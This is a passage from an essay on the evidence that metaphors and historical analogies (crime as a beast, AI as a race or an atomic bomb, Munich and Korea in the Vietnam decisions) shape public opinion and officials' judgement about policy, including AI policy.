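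None of the four experiments found a framing effect. In the largest, with 1,026 people, 53% of those who read about crime as a beast put an enforcement policy first, compared with 55% of those who read about it as a virus and 56% of those who read about it as a problem. Reading about crime at all did change opinions. In the first American experiment, the average number of enforcement rather than reform policies in a person's top two rose from 0.75 before reading to 1.15 afterwards, with no significant difference between the versions.

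Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that neighbourhood watch had changed its meaning. On a scale from 0 for reform to 100 for enforcement, people had given it an average of 59 in their earlier survey but only 37 in 2014. Steen and colleagues had counted it as enforcement, as the original experiments did. Thibodeau and Boroditsky ran the five-option experiment again and combined their results with the most comparable part of Steen's, which gave them 876 people. The coding of that one option reverses the result:

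| Neighbourhood watch counts as | Beast readers who chose enforcement | Virus readers who chose enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | 54% | 61% |
| Reform | 34% | 30% |

They had a good reason to recode the option, since they had asked separate people what it meant. But a four-point gap in a sample of this size is weak evidence, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. Thibodeau and Boroditsky found a statistically significant effect using a model that also controlled for characteristics such as age and party and let the effect differ between men and women. In that model the metaphor influenced women but barely influenced men, although in 2011 they had reported that it influenced both equally.

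Their other new experiment is more convincing because it left out neighbourhood watch and asked 521 people to choose between street patrols and education. Patrols won the support of 61% of those who read that crime was a beast and 53% of those who read that it was a virus. Republicans and Democrats differed by 22 points, nearly three times that 8-point gap, which contradicts the claim that a metaphor matters more than party.

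### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the task. When people write their own answers, a metaphor can influence which idea occurs to them first, whereas a list shows them every idea. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, returned to open-ended answers and found the effect. But the task can't be the whole explanation, because Thibodeau and Boroditsky have also found effects with lists.

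Sample size matters too. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of Δ between two groups when about half of people favour a policy, a researcher needs roughly this many people in each group:

n = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ Δ²

Reliably detecting the 18-point difference of 2011 takes about 120 people per group, while detecting a five-point difference takes nearly 1,600. Steen's largest experiment had about 175 in each of the two groups that read the original beast and virus reports, so it could easily have missed a five-point effect. The first estimates were also probably too high, because a small experiment reaches statistical significance only when its result happens to be large, and significant results are easier to publish.

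Steen and colleagues also suggest that people may need a metaphor only for subjects they find hard to understand, and most people already have opinions about crime. If they are right, comparisons might influence opinions about AI more than opinions about crime, though this argument would weaken as people gain experience using AI.

The two teams also disagree about whether "Crime is a problem" is neutral. Steen and colleagues treated it as neutral, but when Thibodeau and Boroditsky had people rate how severe each phrase made crime seem, "problem" scored 58 out of 100, against 80 for "beast" and 78 for "virus". Anyone comparing "AI is like the atomic bomb" with a neutral phrase will therefore have trouble finding one that sounds equally serious.

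### How large is the usual effect?

*The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* (Sopory and Dillard, 2002) combined earlier experiments that compared metaphors with literal language. It found an average correlation of 0.07 between using a metaphor and changing attitudes, which accounts for about 0.5% of the variation in attitudes. If opinion on a proposal were evenly divided overall, that would correspond to about 53.5% support after a metaphor and 46.5% after a literal message. The correlation was 0.42 under the best conditions, which included a new metaphor, placed early in the message, for something the audience already knew about. This last condition counts against the suggestion that metaphors work best on unfamiliar subjects.

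Later estimates are also small. Across 91 experiments on political messages from 2000 to 2017, metaphorical versions shifted opinion by an average of 0.11 standard deviations more than versions without metaphors, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 54th. The effect was larger on beliefs about the facts (0.29) than on attitudes (0.10), and there was no clear effect on what people intended to do. Experiments published in journals found larger effects than those in dissertations and conference papers, so the true average may be smaller.

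These averages leave out Thibodeau and Boroditsky's 2011 experiments, which had no literal version. Their beast and virus metaphors may push readers in opposite directions, which would make the gap between the two larger than the gap between either one and a literal version.

The effect also depends on how much of the message is built on the comparison. In the same 91 experiments, changing only the metaphorical words had an effect of 0.04, close to zero, while building the whole message around a comparison had an effect of 0.22. A news story can do the latter by treating an election as a contest of strategy, even without military vocabulary. By this measure, a passing mention of the steam engine in a speech about AI should hardly matter, while a policy document organised around a race might. But building a message around a comparison also changes which facts readers learn about, so the comparison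 itself may not explain the whole effect.

Most of these experiments measure opinions within minutes of a single reading. Thibodeau and Boroditsky point out that speakers outside the laboratory can repeat and extend a metaphor, which might produce larger shifts. But opponents can answer with a metaphor of their own. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault reported in 2004 that when people heard two competing frames together, they mostly relied on their own values. In a 2024 review of framing research, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, including Thibodeau, called framing "powerful" but said its effects "are not inevitable" because people can always reframe an issue for themselves.

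### Experiments on AI

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025), Allison Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 470 people to watch either no video or a short one that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Those who saw the companion video believed more strongly that the models had mental capacities such as intentions and memory. The result held in a second study with 604 people, but the videos had mixed effects on how much people relied on a model's answers to factual questions.

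An earlier experiment shows how a comparison can attract people and then disappoint them. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), Pranav Khadpe and colleagues had 260 people plan a trip with what they thought was an AI agent, though a person was secretly writing the replies. People rated the agent more highly when the researchers compared it to someone less competent, such as a toddler, than when they compared it to a professional, even though it performed equally well. But in a separate study, people were more eager to try an agent when the comparison made it sound competent. A company that wants new customers might therefore choose a different metaphor from one that wants satisfied customers.

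In *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) varied how human a chatbot seemed to 1,530 American adults. The chatbot called itself either "I" or "The system", and replied either in text alone or in text and speech. The youngest group, aged 18 to 26, was consistently less inclined than older people to see it as human-like. The same wording may therefore affect generations differently, though the participants weren't reading a comparison.

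Brookings' commentary on policy language, *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), argues that human-like descriptions encourage too much trust and draw attention away from the companies responsible. Chen's experiments give some support to the claim about trust, since people who credit a model with intentions may well trust it for the wrong reasons. The experiments do not test whether such language changes whom people hold responsible or what regulation they want.

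The comparison of AI development to a race comes closer to policy. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018. Some read a nationalist argument for staying ahead of China in AI, some read warnings about the dangers of an arms race, and a control group read no argument. Every group then judged two policies, investing more in military AI and cooperating with China. People who had read about the dangers leaned more towards cooperation than the control group did. Because the race was the subject in every group, the experiment shows that an argument about a race can change minds, but not whether calling AI development a race does.

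For *Metaphors for the War (or Race) Against Climate Change* (2017), Stephen Flusberg, Teenie Matlock and Paul Thibodeau gave about 3,000 Americans a short article about climate change that described the effort to cut emissions as a war, a race or simply an issue. People who read about a war felt more urgency and said they were more willing to save energy than those who read about a race. American officials often use "race" to make AI sound urgent, but this result suggests that "war" may convey more urgency.

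None of these experiments tests a historical analogy for AI. The experiments that do test historical analogies concern how students and experts judge foreign crises. Nobody seems to have run the obvious experiment, which would split people into three groups. One group would read that AI is like the Industrial Revolution, another that it is like the atomic bomb, and the third a plain description with the same facts. Everyone would then say how strictly governments should regulate AI. Detecting a likely effect of about five points would take around 4,700 people, which is large for a survey but feasible.

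The researchers would also have to find out what readers know about the history. "Beast" prompts much the same response in almost everyone, whereas "Industrial Revolution" may remind one reader of rising living standards and another of children in cotton mills. If the first reader wants less regulation as a result and the second wants more, the average will not change, even though the comparison has influenced both.

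### What the public already compares AI with

In June 2025 Gallup asked Americans whether AI was the latest in a long line of technological advances or something very different, and 49% chose each answer. The first answer added that people would learn to use AI to improve their lives, and the second that AI threatened to harm people and society. Because each answer included a judgement about consequences, the poll doesn't directly measure whether people accept historical comparisons.

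Some people would struggle to answer because the question combines whether AI resembles past technology with whether it will do harm. Pope Leo XIV accepts the likeness to the Industrial Revolution but doesn't share the optimism, while Demis Hassabis expects something much bigger and welcomes it. A better survey would ask about likeness and harm separately. Some of the 49% who chose the second answer may simply have been worried, so the result doesn't show how many Americans think history is a poor guide to AI.

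In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked nearly 13,000 Americans to come up with the best metaphor for how AI works. They surveyed monthly samples between May 2023 and August 2024 and identified twenty common types of metaphor in the 11,790 usable answers.

| Type of metaphor | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Tool | 10% |
| Brain | 10% |
| Search engine | 9% |
| Assistant | 8% |
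| Robot | 8% |
| Computer | 7% |
| Library | 5% |
| Force shaping the future | 5% |
| Genie, fortune teller or similar | 4% |
| Teacher | 3% |
| Friend | 2% |
| God | 1% |
| Thief | 0.5% |

None of the twenty types is a historical event. The closest is "the force shaping the future", where one person recalled the arrival of smartphones and imagined giving a caveman an object that makes fire. This is partly because asking "how AI works" invites people to describe a mechanism. Someone who thinks AI will transform society as electricity did could still answer that it works like a search engine. The study therefore provides little evidence about how popular the White House's comparisons are, but it suggests that most people don't think of them first.

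Over the period, people became more likely to compare AI with a teacher, friend or assistant, and less likely to compare it with a computer or search engine. Cheng and colleagues report that human-like descriptions increased by 34% and perceived warmth by 41%, while perceived competence fell by 8%.

To measure how human a metaphor was, they blanked out "AI" and had a language model estimate which pronoun belonged there:

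score = log (probability of "he" or "she" ÷ probability of "it")

"AI is a teacher" scores above zero for human-likeness because "He is a teacher" is a much more likely sentence than "It is a teacher". But the score partly reflects how English speakers use the noun, and a person who chose "teacher" because AI always has an answer may not think it is human-like at all. The warmth scores, based on how close an answer is to lists of warm and cold words, are also imperfect. In the researchers' own examples, "Shoddy thief" counts as warm, and a "forever friend" who can't get up and leave counts as cold. Such mistakes matter less in an average of thousands of answers than in a single answer, so the trend towards human-like metaphors is probably real, though its exact size is doubtful.

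Scholars' metaphors seem to have moved the other way. *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI*, a post on the Making Science Public blog, contrasts a 2024 list that includes oracles and wizards with a 2025 list that includes funhouse mirrors and "theft-tech". The later list comes mainly from academic papers, many of them by critics of AI. The two collections cover different people and mostly different months, so they don't contradict each other.

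### Why a favourite metaphor doesn't explain an opinion

Cheng and colleagues also found that people's metaphors for AI help predict whether they trust it. Age, sex, ethnicity, the date of the survey and use of AI tools accounted for 12% of the variation in trust and 10% of the variation in willingness to adopt AI. Adding the metaphors and the scores derived from them raised these figures to 21% and 18%. People who called AI a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and people who called it a thief trusted it less.

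The study can't show that metaphors change trust or adoption, because the researchers did not give anyone a metaphor. Somebody who already distrusts AI may call it a thief to express that distrust, and the survey invited this by asking people to finish the sentence "AI is like" and then add a "because". Or something else may cause both the metaphor and the distrust. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI* therefore overstates the result when it describes it as evidence for "how trust and adoption can be metaphorically manipulated".

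The same difficulty would affect a survey on regulation, which Cheng and colleagues did not ask about. Imagine 1,000 people, of whom 200 are illustrators. Illustrators are more likely than others to call AI a thief, and they are also more likely to want strict rules, because AI competes with them for work. Suppose the metaphor itself has no effect on anyone:

| | Call AI a thief | Use another metaphor |
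|---|---|---|
| Illustrators | 120 people, of whom 80% want strict rules | 80 people, of whom 80% want strict rules |
| Everyone else | 40 people, of whom 40% want strict rules | 760 people, of whom 40% want strict rules |
| All together | 160 people, of whom 70% want strict rules | 840 people, of whom 44% want strict rules |

People who call AI a thief are 26 percentage points more likely to want strict rules, but within each occupation the metaphor makes no difference. A researcher who asked about occupation could discover this by comparing illustrators who use the metaphor with illustrators who don't. But there are always other causes that nobody thought to ask about, such as a friend losing a job or a chatbot giving terrible advice.

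Random assignment rules out those causes too. If a coin toss decides who reads that AI is a thief, about half the illustrators will read it, and so will about half the people with unemployed friends. Any difference between the two groups' later answers that is too large to be chance must then come from what they read. So a researcher testing whether the metaphor makes people want strict rules would have to show it to many people who would never have thought of it themselves.

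## Do they change the judgement of experts and officials?

Officials have to make quick decisions about unfamiliar problems, and an example from the past may be the only guide they have. They may still be harder to influence than people in a survey, because they usually know more about the subject and have advisers who can tell them where a comparison goes wrong. Researchers can't randomly assign analogies to a president in a crisis, so they have relied mostly on small experiments and archives.

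### Boxcars and small boats

The psychologist Thomas Gilovich tested whether irrelevant reminders of the past influence people. For *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), he asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate imaginary college players. The experts gave higher ratings to players whose descriptions included an irrelevant comparison with a professional in the same position.

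Gilovich then gave 42 political science students an imaginary crisis, in which a large dictatorship threatened a small democracy, and asked what the United States should do. Some students read details that recalled the Second World War, with refugees fleeing in boxcars and a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. Others read details that recalled Vietnam, with refugees in small boats and a briefing in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the secretary of state during that war. The students who read the Second World War details recommended more forceful intervention. But they rated the crisis no more similar to that war than the other students did, so they may not have noticed that the details influenced them.

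These results are more interesting because the coaches and sportswriters were judging something they judged for a living. But the experiments were very small. Even if Gilovich had divided his 42 students into just two groups, he would have needed a true difference of nearly 0.9 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is about eight times the average effect of metaphors in political messages. His experiments are good evidence that irrelevant reminders can affect judgement, but they probably exaggerate the size of the effect.

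*If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?* (Spellman and Holyoak, 1992) helps explain such results by distinguishing how people recall a past case from how they compare it with a new one. Which case they recall depends heavily on superficial similarities, such as the boxcars. They then compare the two cases mainly by their relations, such as who attacked whom and why. An official can therefore reason carefully about a case that came to mind only because of a superficial similarity.

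Their own experiments concern the second step. During the Gulf crisis of 1990–91, supporters of war compared Saddam Hussein with Hitler, while opponents warned of another Vietnam. On 17 and 18 January 1991, just after the war began, 122 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to work out who everyone else would be if Saddam were Hitler. Many didn't know enough history, and 41 gave no match for President George Bush, the United States or both. Of the 42 who gave clear and complete answers, 21 matched Bush with Franklin Roosevelt and the United States with itself. Another 13 matched Bush with Winston Churchill and the United States with Britain. Only eight matched Bush with the leader of one country and the United States with a different country.

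In a second experiment, 76 students first read one of four short histories of the Second World War, all accurate but emphasising different people and countries. When the history emphasised Roosevelt and the United States, 11 students chose that pair and one chose Churchill and Britain. When it emphasised Churchill and Britain, 11 chose that pair and two chose Roosevelt and the United States.

Even people who accept the same analogy can disagree about which part their own country plays. In an analogy with the Second World War, their choice of part might affect policy, because Churchill opposed Hitler early, whereas the United States entered the war only after Japan attacked it. Comparing AI with the atomic bomb leaves a similar choice, since China could be Nazi Germany, which gave up on building a bomb during the war, or the Soviet Union, which copied the American bomb soon afterwards.

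Spellman and Holyoak wrote that it would hardly be an exaggeration to say that "the United States went to war over an analogy". They based this claim on published reports about Western leaders. Their experiments can't confirm it, and they never asked the students who took part whether the United States should fight.

### Khong and the decision to fight in Vietnam

The most detailed evidence about real leaders comes from *Analogies at War* (1992), in which the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong used declassified documents and interviews with senior officials to explain why the United States sent large numbers of combat troops to Vietnam in 1965. He concentrated on comparisons with Korea, where American-led forces had saved the South from a communist invasion in 1950; Munich, where Britain and France had let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in 1938; and Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese communists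 had defeated the French in 1954.

Khong argued that an analogy helps a decision-maker with six tasks. The comparison with Korea provided an answer for each of them:

| Task | What Korea suggested about Vietnam |
|---|---|
| Define the situation | The communist North is attacking the South. |
| Judge what is at stake | A communist victory would encourage aggression elsewhere. |
| Find a policy | Send American troops. |
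| Predict whether it will work | Troops saved South Korea, so they can probably save South Vietnam. |
| Judge whether it is right | Defending the victim of an attack is just. |
| Identify the dangers | China may join the war, as it did in 1950. |

This helps explain why analogies attract busy officials, since one familiar story offers answers to six difficult questions. But a mistake about the first question can lead to mistakes about the other five. If the war in Vietnam was largely a rebellion inside the South, Korea was a poor guide to what American troops could achieve there.

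Khong's argument is strongest on the details of the decision. Nearly all of President Lyndon Johnson's advisers wanted to stop a communist victory, and they favoured a gradual escalation over an all-out attack. The Korean analogy explains that preference, because China had entered the Korean War when American-led forces advanced towards its border. The aim of stopping a communist victory doesn't explain it, and neither does the Munich analogy, whose usual lesson is to confront an aggressor early and firmly. Johnson increased the bombing in stages and did not invade the North. In July 1965 he announced an increase in troops from 75,000 to 125,000, but he did not call up the reserves.

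Johnson also thought about Munich in private. *Beware of Munich* (Khong, 2021) quotes a note he wrote to himself while deciding what to do: "To give in = another Munich." His old friend Senator Mike Mansfield kept telling him that Vietnam was not another Munich, but did not persuade him.

Others in the government criticised the comparison with Korea. George Ball, the under secretary of state, pointed out in October 1964 that the United States had fought in Korea with a United Nations mandate and many allies, and that South Korea had had a stable government. The United States had no such mandate in Vietnam, and South Vietnam's government was unstable. Ball thought the French defeat was a more relevant comparison, but Johnson's other advisers thought the United States was too different from France, a colonial power that had been losing support at home.

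A Rockefeller Foundation essay on AI metaphors describes the same debate as a choice between Munich, an argument for escalation, and Korea, "a quagmire to be avoided". Some American officers did draw that lesson from Korea, but in Khong's account, Johnson's advisers mainly saw it as a reason to expect success. Knowing which past event an official cites is therefore not enough to know what lesson the official drew from it.

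### Reasons or excuses?

Vietnam itself soon became a warning. Record, who wrote for the US Air Force's university about the dangers of such reasoning, considered Munich and Vietnam perhaps the two most influential analogies in American foreign policy. But leaders may choose a policy first and look for a suitable precedent afterwards. The historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. called the past "an enormous grab bag with a prize for everybody", a remark the political scientists David and Prémont quote at the start of their paper about Iraq.

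Taylor and Rourke (1995), in *Historical Analogies in the Congressional Foreign Policy Process*, examined whether analogies changed members' judgement in the congressional debate about the Gulf War. They concluded that members mostly used Munich and Vietnam to justify choices that ideology and party had already determined. The House vote on 12 January 1991 makes this plausible. Republicans voted 164 to 3 for the use of force, so there was almost no difference among them for Munich to explain. Democrats were more divided, with 86 in favour and 179 against, which leaves more for analogies to explain.

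Ideology and analogy are hard to separate, however, because the same event can shape both. Suppose a member of Congress turned against foreign wars because of Vietnam and then spent fifteen years voting against military spending. An analysis that takes ideology into account would find that the Vietnam analogy added nothing in 1991, even though Vietnam had produced the ideology. Taylor and Rourke's result is better evidence that analogies rarely change minds during a debate than that they never influenced anyone.

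Leaders have a reason to use analogies insincerely. Experiments in *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action* found that historical analogies make Americans more confident in their leaders' foreign policy decisions. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* suggests that people who use them have typically already made up their minds. But *Analogies and Metaphors and Foreign Policy Decision Making*, a review of the research, treats analogies as part of how policymakers think and rejects the idea that they are just "cheap talk".

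Both views can be true of the same official, and someone who chooses an analogy to win an argument may come to believe it. Still, the two views lead us to expect different evidence:

| Evidence | If the analogy influenced the decision | If it only justified the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Officials use it before they settle on a policy. | They use it mostly afterwards. |
| Audience | They use it in private as well as in speeches. | They use it mainly in speeches. |
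| Detail | It fits the particular option they choose. | It fits only the general direction. |
| Rebuttal | Some officials change their minds when the comparison fails. | They find another comparison and keep the policy. |

In the Vietnam case, Johnson's note was private and so not meant to persuade the public, though advisers also use analogies in private to persuade each other. The details of the escalation are consistent with the influence of the Korea analogy, but also with Johnson's concern for his domestic agenda. He was trying to get an ambitious programme through Congress, and a large mobilisation could have endangered it. He announced the extra troops on 28 July 1965 and signed the law that created Medicare two days later.

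Ball's criticism of the Korean comparison persuaded few of his colleagues. This may be because the comparison was only an excuse, or because, as Khong argues, people tend to keep believing an analogy after they have seen good evidence against it. Ball's failure fits both explanations equally well. Khong makes a better case that analogies influenced how the United States fought than that they caused it to fight, because Johnson had several other reasons for not wanting to lose South Vietnam.

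Historians can't yet do this kind of research on AI policy. Dean Ball's remark that people in government lack ready-made abstractions for AI suggests that they use comparisons for some of Khong's six tasks, but that is one participant's impression. Private notes would be better evidence on whether the idea of a race with China shaped the Trump administration's policy or only helped to win support for it. American law lets a president withhold confidential advice for up to twelve years after leaving office, so some of these notes might not become public until 2041.

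### Maas's five stages

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas reviewed AI metaphors for the Institute for Law & AI. His review covers much more than formal decisions and describes five stages at which a metaphor can influence what happens to a technology.

The first stage is invention. In the early 2000s, after General Motors cancelled its EV1 electric car, the phrase "computer on wheels" may have helped keep engineers and investors interested in electric vehicles. In the Soviet Union, by contrast, official campaigns in the early 1950s denounced cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, as a "bourgeois pseudoscience". Philosophers rejected the comparison between people and machines, and researchers came to treat computers as tools for thinking rather than machines that might think. The Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the term "AI" until 1987.

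Metaphors may also influence who studies a technology. Maas reports an argument that comparing software code with legal texts helped legal scholars examine what code means and does in society. At the third stage, a metaphor can help put a subject on the political agenda. Vivid accounts of injuries seem to have helped campaigns against landmines and blinding lasers, though the same approach has worked less well against "killer robots".

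The fourth stage is policymaking, where a metaphor can make some rules seem more natural than others. If officials see AI as a product, they will probably turn to product-safety law, which may miss risks that arise during development. The last stage is legislation and the courts. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for what their users post. If courts decide a chatbot is like a search engine, its developer may get some of that protection. If they decide it creates its own content, the developer may be liable for false or unlawful statements.

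Maas also sorts 55 descriptions of AI into five groups:

| What the description concerns | Example | What Maas thinks it emphasises |
|---|---|---|
| What AI is | Black box | Opacity and loss of human control |
| How AI works | "Stochastic parrot" | Bias and the absence of real understanding |
| How people relate to AI | Animal | Liability, and perhaps protection from abuse |
| How people use AI | Nuclear weapon | State races and proliferation |
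| What AI does to society | Pollutant | Damage to the quality of online information |

Only a few of the 55 entries in Maas's catalogue are historical comparisons, such as electricity and the "fourth industrial revolution". Several others, such as "software" and "labor substitute", are closer to plain descriptions than to analogies. In the last column, Maas gives his own suggestions about what each entry brings to mind, but he doesn't try to show that officials who heard a given description went on to choose the matching policy.

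### How much influence does the review document?

Most of the review argues that metaphors are likely to matter, and a smaller part documents cases in which they did. The best-documented cases come from the courts, because judges have to publish their reasons. In the mid-2000s, American courts ruling on censorship by search engines tended to compare the search engines to older things such as newspaper editorials. But a judge can choose an analogy to justify a decision already made, so a published ruling doesn't settle whether the analogy caused the decision.

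Other cases have plausible rival explanations. The American military called the internet "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land, sea, air and space, and Maas says that this supported the creation of US Cyber Command. But malicious software had got into the military's classified networks in 2008, the year before the defence secretary ordered the new command. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* summarises Maas as saying that the term helped to justify the military's role, which we'd expect if the decision came first. In the Soviet case, Maas notes that the campaign against cybernetics did not affect the early development of computers, which the state and the military badly wanted.

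The experiment that Maas cites on policy preferences is the 2011 study of crime as a beast or a virus, and later researchers found much smaller effects or none. He also reports a finding by P. M. Krafft and colleagues that policymakers more often define AI by human-like performance, while AI researchers prefer to define it by technical function. Krafft and colleagues suggest that this might direct policy towards future threats, but perhaps some policymakers chose those definitions because they were already worried about the future. Fisher and Severini claim that beliefs about the history of technology drive forecasts of AGI, but this claim has a similar weakness, since they analysed what experts wrote and not how they reached their opinions.

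The review is useful for identifying where analogies might influence decisions about AI, but it offers only weak evidence of how large that influence is. Some of the court cases it discusses were undecided when Maas wrote, so they could show only that different analogies would have different legal consequences if judges accepted them.

### The European Parliament's warning

The European Parliament's research service warned about AI metaphors in *What if we chose new metaphors for artificial intelligence?* (Boucher, 2021), starting with the word "intelligence". Like Brookings five years later, Boucher warned that human-like descriptions encourage too much trust and make it less clear who is responsible. He added that they present people and computers as competitors for the same work, when the two could do different parts of it.

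Boucher then criticised the metaphor of a "global AI race", which often leaves the European Union "struggling for a bronze medal" behind the United States and China. He argued that a single finish line doesn't suit AI, because AI is a range of technologies and countries want different things from them. He reported that talk of an arms race is worse, because critics say it closes down debate and makes spending on military AI look necessary.

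Boucher suggested talking about specific uses, such as "biometric identification in public spaces", because people who disagree about AI in general may agree about those. This is sensible advice for many laws but would be less useful for a general-purpose model whose uses nobody can list in advance. He also praised the proposed AI Act for defining AI by specific techniques. Legislators later replaced the list of techniques with a more general definition, based on how a system infers outputs from its inputs.

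His replacement metaphors are less convincing because they also involve competition. He proposed an "AI Olympics", which would celebrate many kinds of achievement, and "moonshots", after the Apollo programme. But the Olympics rank athletes with gold, silver and bronze medals, and the United States went to the Moon to beat the Soviet Union.

Boucher gave a plausible account of what such language might do, but no evidence that it had changed a decision. His warning did not end the use of the metaphor in Brussels. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, accepted that there was an AI race but rejected the view that Europe was too late, saying the race was far from over.

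### An experiment with state legislators

At least one large experiment has tested messages about AI on real officials. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some emails contained a story, some contained expert information, and a control group received only background about the think tank. According to The Living Library, one story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

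Stories increased engagement by 34% compared with the control group, and expert information increased it by 28%. These increases are relative, so if 50 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the basic email, about 67 would have responded to a story and 64 to expert information. Offices were equally interested in AI as an ethical issue and as an economic one, and the response was greater in states with less experience of AI.

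This is strong evidence that stories can get officials' attention, because the researchers assigned the emails and the offices did not know the emails were part of an experiment. It doesn't show that stories changed anyone's judgement, because Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone clicked a link, or registered for or attended a webinar. An aide might click on a story about China and then advise the legislator to ignore it. A story about competition with China also doesn't have to contain an analogy.

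Researchers could adapt the design to test an analogy. They might send some offices a briefing that compares AI with the space race, send others the same facts without the comparison, and ask both groups to rank several bills. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) describes how interested groups already promote economic, geopolitical and ethical ways of looking at AI to influence American policymakers. This test would show whether their efforts work.

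### The RAND workshop

The research organisation RAND and the Long Run Institute, which applies history to present-day decisions, tried to use history more deliberately at a workshop in Washington on 12 June 2024. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the event. The 12 participants included business leaders, financiers, technologists, executive branch staff and two former members of Congress, one from each party. Most already had some connection with one of the organisers.

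The workshop used backcasting, in which participants start from a desirable future and work out how society could have got there. Each of two groups received a scenario set in 2045. In "Rising Choir", robots do over 95% of daily tasks, and billions of people use an AI tool to take part directly in political decisions. The world economy has grown twentyfold, which would require about 16% growth a year from 2025. In "The Singularis", people with AI-enhanced bodies live happily alongside people without them, and everybody works ten hours a week.

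In the morning, the groups imagined that they had written a best-selling book in 2045 explaining how all this had happened, and a journalist interviewed them about it. Over lunch, historians presented three case studies, one about machines that displaced workers, one about electricity, investment and stock market bubbles, and one about the monopolies of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The groups then revised their accounts.

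Lempert and colleagues report that the discussions broadened in the afternoon. In the morning, the Rising Choir group had mostly questioned the scenario, including its assumptions about growth. After lunch it discussed whether twentieth-century institutions could survive, and it recalled the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's examples of people managing complicated problems without orders from a central government. The Singularis group moved from medical enhancement to regulation and investment. Some of its participants blamed regulation for ending innovation in the railways, while others blamed trade unions.

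By the end of the day, participants wanted a more flexible regulatory system and governance that would encourage innovation while protecting the public. They thought governments might have to rethink competition law, because AI monopolies could form quickly. Some suggested that AI services could eventually become essential utilities, with rules to keep them affordable and reliable. Participants also favoured international cooperation and worried that universities and government laboratories had too little money and expertise to give independent advice.

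Several of these ideas resemble the case studies, especially the one on monopolies. But the Rising Choir group had already complained in the morning that large technology companies monopolise AI tools. The organisers had also sent everyone the 30 pages of case studies before the workshop, so these may have influenced the morning discussion too, if participants had read them.

Even without this problem, the afternoon would have differed from the morning. People who have spent an hour criticising a scenario usually run out of criticisms and move on, and they speak more freely once they know each other. A second group that heard a lunchtime talk about something else would have shown how much of the change came from the historical case studies. The workshop had no such group, and Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that they did not formally evaluate the effect of the case studies.

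A broader discussion isn't necessarily better, either. After hearing about earlier technologies, the Rising Choir group argued that AI would be less transformational than some people expect and would certainly not lead to a technological singularity, a point at which AI improves itself beyond human control. Adam Tooze might see this as familiar history making people complacent, but the history may instead have protected the group from hype. We can't tell which from the workshop, because nobody measured what the participants believed beforehand.

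Lempert and colleagues suggest that future organisers survey participants before and after the workshop, analyse what they say, and compare workshops with and without case studies. The comparison would need many more people, because members of a group influence each other and researchers therefore have to compare whole groups. This workshop had only two. Detecting even a large effect of 0.8 standard deviations would take about 25 groups with case studies and 25 without, or 300 people in groups of six. Participants would also have to make predictions that someone could check later. Otherwise, researchers could find out whether history had changed participants' judgement, but not whether it had improved it.

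## How can an analogy be tested before it guides policy?

At the RAND workshop, the organisers chose the historical cases and told everyone about them. More often, a comparison appears partway through a speech or briefing, and an official may not notice it. *Narrative Frames* (Stone, 2026) includes a checklist of metaphors that can help people spot such comparisons.

Stone started with 685 metaphors from MetaNet, a database that grew out of Lakoff and Johnson's work and has entries such as "argument is war". He took the second half of each entry and grouped similar ones, so "attacking", "battlefield" and "invading a territory" all went under war. He then matched his groups to the labels in 82 studies of political language, which often used different words for the same frame, such as "conflict" and "battle". This gave him 49 "narrative frames", made up of 22 main frames and 27 variants. The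 journey frame, for example, has race and quest as variants.

Stone describes in detail what two of the frames, war and race, emphasise and leave out. Talk of a race draws attention to speed and rivals, and away from what lies "beyond the finish line", such as long-term effects on society. Talk of war adds an enemy and can make extreme measures seem justified. "Arms race" combines the two. People can also look for missing frames. An official who has drafted a speech about racing could try the healthcare frame instead, and would probably write about trials before release and monitoring afterwards.

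Stone leaves it to future research to test whether two people using the list would classify the same speech the same way. Some of his own examples are debatable. He counts "deploying AI safety" as war language, but programmers routinely talk about deploying software without any military meaning in mind. He also swaps the usual terms, calling argument rather than war the source in "argument is war". The main limitation for historical analogies is that none of the 49 frames is for past events. Steam engines could go under machines, Beethoven's piano under music and the atomic bomb under war, but those labels would hide that the speaker is making a claim about the past.

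A simple way to find that claim is to rewrite the sentence without the comparison. "We need a Manhattan Project for AI" might become "The government should spend a great deal on AI, quickly and in secret". The new sentence gives no reason for the haste or the secrecy. Readers who found the original convincing must have supplied the reasons themselves from what they know about the Second World War.

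### Known, unclear and presumed

Richard Neustadt, a political scientist who had advised presidents, and the historian Ernest May taught American officials how to use history. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), they recommended first listing what is known, unclear and presumed about the present situation, then listing how a past case resembles it and how it differs. Listing presumptions separately helps because a vivid precedent can make them feel like facts.

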